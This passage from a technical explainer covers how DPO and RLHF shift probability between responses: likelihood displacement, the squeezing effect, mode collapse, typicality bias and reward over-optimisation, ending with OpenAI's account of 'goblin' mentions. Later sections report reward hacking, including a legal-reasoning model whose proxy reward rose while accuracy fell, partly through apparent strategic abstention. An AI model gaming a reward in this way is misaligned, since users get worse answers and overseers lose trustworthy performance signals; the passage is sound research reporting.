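The product g_c·g_r is large when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. If it exceeds g_c·g_c, lowering the rejected response's probability reduces the chosen response's probability by more than training on the chosen response raises it. Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2, and their product is 1.6. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one's by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.8.

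The gap grows by the squared length of g_c − g_r, so a small enough step never reduces it. Jian and colleagues state this guarantee for the probabilities, but in general it holds only for their logarithms. If the chosen response's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected response's falls from 0.02 to 0.002, their ratio rises from 10 to 50, so the gap between the logarithms grows, but the difference between the probabilities shrinks from 0.18 to 0.098.

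During the training of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the chosen responses gained probability slowly at first and then lost it, while the rejected responses lost probability throughout. The expression for the chosen response changed from positive to negative, as it must under the formula.

Some researchers blame the rejected response in particular. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO* that driving its probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that a small change in probability affects the loss more when it is made to the less probable response. Lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm as much as raising another from 0.2 to 0.4. Once the rejected response is the less probable of the two, lowering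 its probability therefore reduces the loss more than raising the chosen response's probability by the same small amount. The chosen response may well be the less probable one at the start, in which case the imbalance initially favours raising it. In terms of log-probabilities, the two pushes are always equal, so the imbalance cannot by itself explain why chosen responses become less probable. For that to happen, training on one response must also affect the probability of the other.

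### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one response must raise the probability of others, because probabilities add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland show that much of the gain can go to whatever output was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. The effect comes from the last step of a language model's calculation, which turns a score for each possible next token into a probability by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

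Gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability by changing every token's score. With a step of size 1, it lowers the target's score by 1 minus the target's probability and raises every other token's score by that token's own probability. If another token has probability 0.80, its score therefore rises by 0.80, while the score of a token with probability 0.04 rises by only 0.04.

Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. The first three tokens' scores rise by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04, and the last token's score falls by 0.99. Raising e to each change gives factors of 2.226, 1.162, 1.041 and 0.372. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 1.780, 0.174, 0.042 and 0.004, which add up to 2.000. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The table compares them with the result of pushing down the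 most likely token instead.

| Token | Before | After pushing down the fourth | After pushing down the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When training pushes down the fourth token, the first token's probability rises by 0.09. Only 0.008 of this comes from the fourth token, whose probability was already low. The rest comes from the second and third tokens, whose probabilities fall by almost half even though the data gave no reason to lower them. When training pushes down the first token, the other three all become more likely.

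In both cases, for a very small step, a token other than the target gains probability only if its probability exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, minus the target's probability. The squares here add up to 0.664. If the target is the fourth token, the threshold is 0.654, and only the first token exceeds it. If the target is the first token, the threshold is below zero, so every other token exceeds it. The effect is therefore strongest when the model is already confident and the target is unlikely.

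Ren and Sutherland prove that the target always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. Their proof covers a simple classifier in which training changes only the final layer. A step of size 1 is also much larger than those in real fine-tuning, where large changes build up over many small steps.

DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which can prevent squeezing where the two responses share a context. Suppose the chosen response begins "You should restart the router" and the rejected one "You should perchance restart the router". The words "You should" receive equal and opposite pushes, which cancel. The context is still the same at the next word. Pushing "perchance" down would raise the scores of all the other tokens, and pushing "restart" up would lower them by the same amount, so only the scores of "restart" and "perchance" change. If "restart"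 were the second token in the table and "perchance" the fourth, the new probabilities would be about 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.003. The chosen token's probability more than doubles, and the most likely token's probability falls.

Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their contexts differ and the updates no longer cancel. Training pushes down the probability of every later token in the rejected response, in a context that the chosen response never reaches. Two long answers usually diverge within a few words, so this applies to hundreds of tokens. The effects also spread to similar contexts, because the network processes them in similar ways.

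Off-policy rejected responses make squeezing stronger because more of their tokens are unlikely under the model. With on-policy responses, the target in the example would be the first token 80% of the time. Averaged over many samples, the changes to the scores from pushing down on-policy responses cancel exactly, and only the effect of the preference between responses remains. When another writer supplies the tokens, the average push down raises the score of every token that the model uses more often than that writer does. If nothing offsets this push, it exaggerates the differences between the model's style and the other writer's.

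To test this in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs each from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of responses outside the training data, such as rephrasings by GPT-4 and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the rephrasings of both all lost probability. The chosen responses lost it more slowly than their rephrasings, while the rejected responses lost it faster than theirs.

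The researchers then measured the combined log-probability of the most likely token at each position along the chosen response. It rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. The model became much more certain of its first choice at each position, whether or not that token was the one in the chosen response. Longer SFT beforehand, which made the model more confident, also made the probability of the other responses fall faster.

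An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added the rejected responses to the SFT data so that these responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The combined log-probability of the top tokens then dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than in the ordinary run, and the other responses lost probability more slowly.

### When the chosen and rejected responses are similar

Likelihood displacement has causes other than squeezing. In the router example, the chosen token always gains probability where the responses diverge, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where it loses probability even there.

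They used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a single token as the answer. They first trained three models on the preferred answers with SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

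Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to much worse answers, as in these two cases, and benign when it moves to answers about as good as the chosen response. In one benign case, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 while other spellings of the word, such as lower-case "yes", became more likely.

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between many training examples or tokens, or to the SFT stage. But displacement occurred even with one prompt and one-token answers, where no such interference is possible. It also occurred in base models that had not undergone SFT, and with another preference loss.

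Razin and colleagues instead explain it by how models represent tokens. Before predicting a token, the network condenses the context into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding, and its score is the dot product of the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the score of any token whose unembedding points the same way, even if that token appears in no preference pair.

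A made-up example with two numbers per token shows how "Yes" can gain probability when training favors "No" over "Never". The first number stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1), which points away from both emphasis and negation. A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. If the tokens started at probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, they end at about 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. "No" is now about ten times as likely as "Never" instead of three times, as intended, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled. In a real model, training also adjusts the unembeddings themselves, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

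For longer responses, hidden embeddings at many positions matter. Razin and colleagues derive a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES. Let S_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and S_r the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S_c·S_r − S_c·S_c

A higher score means that the model represents the chosen and rejected responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger drop in the chosen response's probability. The formula closely resembles Jian and colleagues' condition for a fall in that probability, but uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes the change at only one instant, so the score needed testing in practice.

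The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and another dataset, AlpacaFarm, by CHES. They took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability the chosen responses lost. Chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the high-scoring groups and gained it in the low-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted how much probability was lost. Two responses can therefore have similar wording without causing much displacement.

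The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. Nearly all products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Training on pairs in which the chosen response is shorter may therefore be especially likely to lower that response's probability, although Razin and colleagues did not isolate the effect of length.

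In their main experiment, they tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose the better response when both had the same label. Because the model already refused most of these requests, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. DPO lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% after the same training on its own responses. Both models also refused much less often on prompts they had not seen in training.

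The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training with DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone reduced refusals about as much as training on the full set, even though the pairs of compliant answers contained no refusals whose probability training could directly lower.

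These pairs were on-policy, so on-policy data do not guarantee that chosen responses keep their probability. Two samples from one model may be too alike, and off-policy responses may be too unlikely. In the same study, DPO on human-labelled pairs of responses from various other models caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common. They think displacement is often benign in general-purpose assistants, because DPO has improved many of them. They had not tested whether filtering by CHES helps in ordinary instruction-following.

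A pair of responses that differ only in style may cause the same problem. Two versions of an answer with the same facts, one warm and one neutral, might have very similar hidden embeddings. Training on them could then favour a third style that neither version has, just as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. No experiment here tests this, and edit distance failed to predict the problem, so we shouldn't assume that similar wording is enough to cause it.

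### Losses that continue through training

Chosen responses that start to lose probability may not regain it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three.

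This figure comes from one main setup, which used a β of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the earlier examples, and a method called LoRA that trains only a small set of added parameters. At that β, the weight on the two pushes falls to half its starting value only when the difference between the log-ratios reaches about 110, so training can keep pushing strongly on a pair for a long time. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, but only 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

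Pipano and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the decline. They prove that the DPO loss can be derived from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset, as well as from the usual penalty, which covers all possible responses. Under the narrower penalty, the best solution can cut the probability of the dataset responses to 1/e (about 37%) of its original value or less, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This is because each response contributes t log t to the penalty, where t is the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and this term is smallest at t = 1/e rather than at t = 1. In the full penalty, the terms for responses whose probability rises offset this effect, but the narrower penalty omits the terms for responses outside the dataset. The proof concerns ideal solutions and does not show that real training moves towards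 them.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland's results suggest that the lost probability goes to the model's most likely outputs. Jian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and illustrate it with one question, "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained the model to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The model's most likely output was in neither group but still gained probability. The correct answers also gained probability, so the test shows only that an output can gain without being one of the chosen responses.

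Cho and colleagues found that DPO can move probability to responses outside the training data. They built a small network with four possible responses to each of four prompts and trained it on two responses per prompt. DPO sometimes made the other two more likely. They also trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, far longer than a normal run. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily, so the probability of other responses must have risen.

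These findings are compatible. When the pairs are off-policy, the model's most likely response is usually outside the dataset, so probability that moves towards it also leaves the dataset. Cho and colleagues' measurement on the Qwen model shows which responses lost probability but not which gained it. The accounts differ only if previously unlikely responses gain probability, which can happen through the geometry Razin and colleagues describe.

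Ma and colleagues argue that unlikely responses gain most when the dataset differs greatly from the model's own output. They simulated 100 responses arranged along a line, with the model's usual responses around one point and the raters' favourites around another. When pairs were drawn evenly from the whole line, DPO gave the strongest upward push to responses beyond the raters' favourites, on the side away from the model's usual responses. If the line represented length, the strongest push would go to answers longer than the raters liked best. When the pairs came from the model itself, DPO and a comparison method modelled on RLHF gave similar results. The simulation assumes that training on one response does not directly affect the scores of others, which is almost the opposite of Razin and colleagues' explanation. In Ma and colleagues' formula, a response's gain is proportional to its current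 probability, so a very unlikely response remains rare for some time even under a strong push.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, disagree more fundamentally. They argue that displacement can occur as the distribution flattens and probability moves from the most likely responses to many others. They describe what training changes by dividing each response's new probability by its old one and rescaling the ratios to add up to 1. If a few responses dominate the result, the model has learned something narrow and its distribution becomes more concentrated. If the result is spread widely, the distribution becomes flatter, and chosen responses that were already likely lose probability. They argue that general instruction-following data usually produce the second pattern, because a good answer has many different qualities, and that narrower changes help more with factual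 questions.

The four-token table suggests how squeezing and smoothing can both occur. Pushing down an unlikely token concentrated probability on the most likely one, while pushing down the most likely token spread probability over the others. Won and colleagues' synthetic test of smoothing resembles the second case. They drew the rejected responses from a more concentrated version of the reference model, so training mainly pushed down the model's most common outputs. Their theory also assumes that the pairs cover all possible responses, which no real dataset does.

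Training is therefore most likely to concentrate probability on the model's most probable outputs when the rejected responses are off-policy, the model is already confident after long SFT, and DPO runs for many epochs. It is more likely to smooth the distribution when the rejected responses are the model's own most common answers. Gains for previously unlikely responses are harder to predict because they depend on how the model represents the two responses in a pair. Real datasets can combine all of these conditions, and probability may move in different directions for different prompts.

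### From probabilities to style

A fall in the probability of one chosen response has almost no direct effect on what users see. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, chosen responses had log-probabilities of roughly −130 before SFT, so a model would write such a response word for word about once in 10^56 attempts. Style depends on the combined probability of all the responses that share a feature. A chosen answer with a bulleted list can become half as probable while the share of answers with lists doubles, if other answers with lists gain enough probability.

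If the lost probability goes to the model's most likely outputs, its existing habits become stronger. Suppose a model opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly", a word that never appears in the chosen or rejected responses. Squeezing could still raise that rate, and searching the preference data for the word would not reveal the cause. Less common openings would become rarer even though no rater had objected to them. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. They saw such repetition in their own models, and less of it when they modified SFT to weaken squeezing.

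If training raised the probability of unlikely responses outside the data, the model would instead develop new habits, in styles that no rater had compared. Smoothing, which spreads probability more evenly across responses, would make the model's answers more varied in style and its usual phrasing less common. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to sample answers before and after training, count features such as openings and lists, and measure the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

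Ren and Sutherland's experiments with rephrased responses come closest to separating style from content. GPT-4 rewrote each chosen response in two ways, once with the same meaning in different words and once with a different meaning in the same format. During SFT, the versions that kept the format usually had the higher probability. The researchers suggest that SFT may teach format more than meaning, though shared words or sentence patterns could also explain the result. During DPO, the two versions lost probability at a similar rate, so there is no sign that the chosen response's format kept its probability better than its meaning did.

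## How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Preference training can turn a feature that raters barely favour into one that appears in almost every response. The formula for the best possible model, which is the same for RLHF and DPO, shows how this happens. It describes the result of perfect training, while the gradients in the previous section describe single steps.

### From raters' choices to a model's frequencies

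The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales. Dividing the result for one response by the result for another removes the rescaling factor Z(x):

π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_opt(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β)

Suppose that a stylistic feature adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward of every response that has it, and that responses with and without it are otherwise equally good. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives the same rule for the feature as a whole:

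new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

The odds here are the share of responses with the feature divided by the share without it.

The Bradley–Terry model converts a choice rate into a reward difference, Δ. In Juzek and Ward's rating experiment, people chose the abstract with more AI-associated words 52.4% of the time. That result was hard to distinguish from chance, but it can serve as an example of a slight preference. A choice rate of 52.4% gives Δ = ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If 1% of the reference model's responses have the feature, the share at the optimum depends on β as follows.

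| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99% |

The multiplier on the model's odds is the raters' odds, 0.524/0.476 or about 1.10, raised to the power 1/β. It equals the raters' odds when β = 1, but when β = 0.01 the raters' 10% advantage compounds 100 times.

When β is small, the penalty for departing from the reference model does not stop a slight preference from becoming a strong habit. Raising the feature's frequency from 1% to 99% of responses increases expected reward by about 0.094. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is about 4.5 for this change. That makes the penalty 0.045 at β = 0.01, but 0.45 at β = 0.1, nearly five times the gain in reward.

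Some real preferences are much stronger than 52.4%. In the sample of Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the list won 65.5% of the time when only one response was a list. If the list format caused all of that advantage, Δ would be 0.64, and at β = 0.1 a model that used lists in 20% of its answers would come to use them in more than 99%. This is an upper estimate, because some of the advantage probably comes from the lists having better content.

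A reward model also turns the raters' slight preference into a consistent one. If it has learned a score difference of exactly 0.096, it scores the response with the feature higher whenever two responses are otherwise equal, even though the raters chose the feature only slightly more than half the time. A developer who samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore get the feature whenever the other qualities are tied.

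Real training can miss the optimum in either direction. It can stop short, as Ziegler and colleagues' runs did, and it can move some features much more than others. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO runs on MultiPref, a set of human judgments, made answers 96 tokens longer, far more than the variation between repeated runs. The same data hardly affected markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the markdown rate went from 56.0% before training to 56.7% after.

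Training can also exaggerate the raters' preferences. If each pair has a single label, that label records which response won but not that its chance of winning was only 52.4%. DPO recovers the 52.4% only by averaging over many similar pairs. A model that memorises the pairs individually can keep lowering its loss by widening every margin, and the reward differences implied by its probabilities then grow much larger than the raters' preferences justify.

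### When raters prefer typical text

The example so far concerns a feature that makes text less typical. Typicality bias works on the whole distribution instead, and Zhang and colleagues derive its effect from the same formula. Substituting their expression for the reward, in which α is the strength of the bias, gives

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp([r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)] / β)

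The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Since ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it disappears in the rescaling. The middle term, exp((α/β) log π_ref), is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in the formula leaves

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution by making probable responses more likely and improbable ones less likely. Differences in true reward can still outweigh this effect. But where many answers are equally good, as with jokes or story openings, r_true is the same for all of them, so the model favors the more typical ones.

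Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.57, the value Zhang and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer, and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7. Raising the three probabilities to the power γ and rescaling gives 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%, so the second and third answers become rare even if no rater dislikes them.

This calculation exaggerates the effect on long answers, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for a response of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). For a 150-token answer at β = 0.1, that is 1.04 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent this close to 1 can matter, because whole responses differ enormously in probability. In HelpSteer, being more typical by one standard deviation multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy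 multiplies that response's relative probability by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33. The bias therefore probably sharpens a model's distribution, but by much less than γ = 6.7 suggests.

The derivation also treats the model that defines typicality and the reference model as the same. They measured typicality with a base model, but preference training usually starts from a model after SFT. In that case the optimum is

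π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

and the bias pulls the model towards what is typical of pretraining text, which need not be what the SFT model already writes most often.

### An objective with a concentrated optimum

A model may develop a strong habit even without biased raters. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the training objective itself is often maximized by a model with a narrow range of responses, even with good data and unlimited computing power. They examine how the ratio of two responses' probabilities changes with the responses' rewards and reference probabilities.

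When two responses are equally likely under the reference model, only the reward difference matters, and a small β magnifies it. With a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the higher-scoring response becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a tiny and perhaps meaningless difference can determine which one the fine-tuned model favors.

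When two responses have equal rewards, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem do, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model for any value of β, so an unusual correct solution remains less likely than a common one.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference log-probability, β determines which one the model favours. In one simulation, the safer response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the better one had 1.0 and −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated model did favour the safer response at β = 0.15 and the better one at 0.10.

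The argument assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the model is flexible enough to represent it. "Concentrated" here means that some high-reward responses do not get a high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the KL penalty prevents collapse because every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability. Huang's *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model* likewise proves that the probabilities of disfavoured outputs shrink but never reach zero if rewards are finite. Both statements are correct, but in the 52.4% example at β = 0.001, responses without the favoured feature keep a share of about 2 × 10^−40, which a reader would not notice is different from zero.

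Collapse onto a single answer is mainly a risk for short outputs, because a specific long response usually starts with a very low probability. If a response has a reference log-probability of −130, like the chosen responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, multiplying its probability by 10^43 would still not make that exact text likely. In long outputs, probability can instead concentrate on a feature that many different responses share, which takes a far smaller reward difference.

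GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a very short output. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random and gave both answers the same reward. The model ended up producing only one of the numbers in all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β values and random seeds. That number was usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

This result goes further than the theory. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio between 1 and 2, so something in the training process must have made runs drop one of the numbers, and made a few settle on the less likely one. A model that produces 1 more often also gets rewarded for it more often, so an early lead tends to grow, and chance can give either number that lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the pressure to maximise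 average reward. In its account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers must tune it carefully.

The narrowing was much milder with open-ended prompts and a learned reward model than in the shorter test, where the model collapsed onto one response. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with two standard algorithms. Variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 on their scale, while variety in word sequences rose from 0.413 to about 0.50.

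### When the score keeps rising

A reward model only approximates what raters prefer, and training hard against it favours outputs that it scores too highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a rare output can take over. A model produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which is high enough for the rare output to give it the highest reward. If the spurious scores are, say, 0, 0 and 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the optimum changes with β like this:

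| | Share of the rare output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation improves quality because it mostly moves probability from the mediocre output to the good one. Further optimisation moves probability to the output that the reward overrates, and quality falls while the reward continues to rise.

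*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the classic measurements. Its experiments replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model and treated that model's scores as the measure of true quality, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined. The experiments covered both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

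Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further departure from the reference model brings no more true improvement. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles log M, so 500 times as much data supports roughly twice the departure and a gain about 40% larger.

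They tested the effect of the amount of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they selected among up to 8,192 responses. The best gold score they could reach grew with the amount of data much as predicted, although log M fitted almost as well as its square root in some settings. They did not train a language model against these rewards or use human judgments, so the exact limit for ordinary preference training remains uncertain.

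Over-optimisation is not inevitable, and it occurs with more than one method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless, because it does not change how responses are ranked. Depending on how errors in the reward relate to the responses that training favours, quality can improve throughout training or decline from the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in RLHF, DPO and selection among samples. It adds that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but with diminishing returns.

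Changing style features is an especially easy way to raise a reward. If a model already writes lists in 20% of its answers, making it always write them requires a KL divergence of at most ln 5, or 1.6, compared with 6.9 for an insight that appears in one answer in a thousand. Lists, hedges and extra paragraphs also fit almost any prompt, so one change in habit can earn reward everywhere, whereas a correct answer to one question rarely helps with the next. If the reward model overrates such a feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with padding, training will tend to reinforce it.

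*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model's proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but the added legal style did not make them better. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model avoiding an answer.

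Discouraging one easy way of satisfying the preference training may also make a model rely more on another. In *BA-DPO*'s tests, a version of DPO that penalises length cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the markdown rate to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO.

### Raters, the objective or earlier fine-tuning

A strong habit could come from the raters' preferences, from an objective that amplifies them, or from SFT that narrowed the model before preference training began. The rule for odds includes all three, since the raters and the reward model determine Δ, the developer chooses β, and SFT sets the old odds.

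Suppose SFT raises a model's use of lists from 5% to 20%, and preference training then applies a Δ of 0.2 at β = 0.1. The share of lists rises to 65%, which neither stage would have produced alone. The same preference training would have raised the original 5% only to 28%, and SFT alone would have left the share at 20%.

The argument against SFT as the sole cause is that it doesn't inherently narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes four chat models fine-tuned on people's answers to social surveys. Before this fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers in three of the four models. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 in all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the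 human level. SFT therefore tends to make a model as varied as its data, so it can still narrow a model when the data come from only one or two other models.

SFT is a plausible source of much of the narrowing in practice. In the one model family Zhang and colleagues followed through training, about 70% of the loss of variety in poems came at SFT, before any preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the largest average loss also came at SFT in two versions of Olmo 3, although the split between SFT and DPO varied with the training data. Typicality bias may well contribute, but neither result supports treating it as the main cause everywhere.

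The objective does not fully explain the habit either. The theory predicts the most concentration when reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, yet Karouzos and colleagues measured a slight rise in variety when Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained this way. The models had already lost most of their variety, so it could not fall much further, and training stopped long before any theoretical optimum. Still, the result shows that weak regularisation does not guarantee further collapse in a run of ordinary length.

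Changing the reward can reverse the effect. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen chat model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. They then trained it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalising those it produced too often. The probability of heads fell to 4%. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to match a distribution when the reward is designed for that. Ordinary preference rewards score each response separately, so they don't penalise a model for giving the same kind of response too often.

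The raters' role is clearest where the direction of a habit varies, because the objective only amplifies preferences and cannot choose which features to favour. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.1 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, so post-training had removed a small existing tendency. *The Last Fingerprint* concludes that RLHF determines the outcome, but the Llama comparison cannot show this, because the finished model had also been through SFT and the companies' models differ in many other ways. A negative Δ would have this effect, though, because the same β that makes a slightly favoured feature common also makes a slightly disfavoured one disappear.

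## Style habits traced back to their training data

The rule for odds explains how training could turn a rare feature into a habit, but not where a particular model's habit came from. Finding the source requires access to the training data or the rewards, which companies rarely publish. So outsiders depend on a company's account of its own investigation, or on open models whose developers released their data.

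### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

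Mentions of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and where they appeared was a clue to the cause. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

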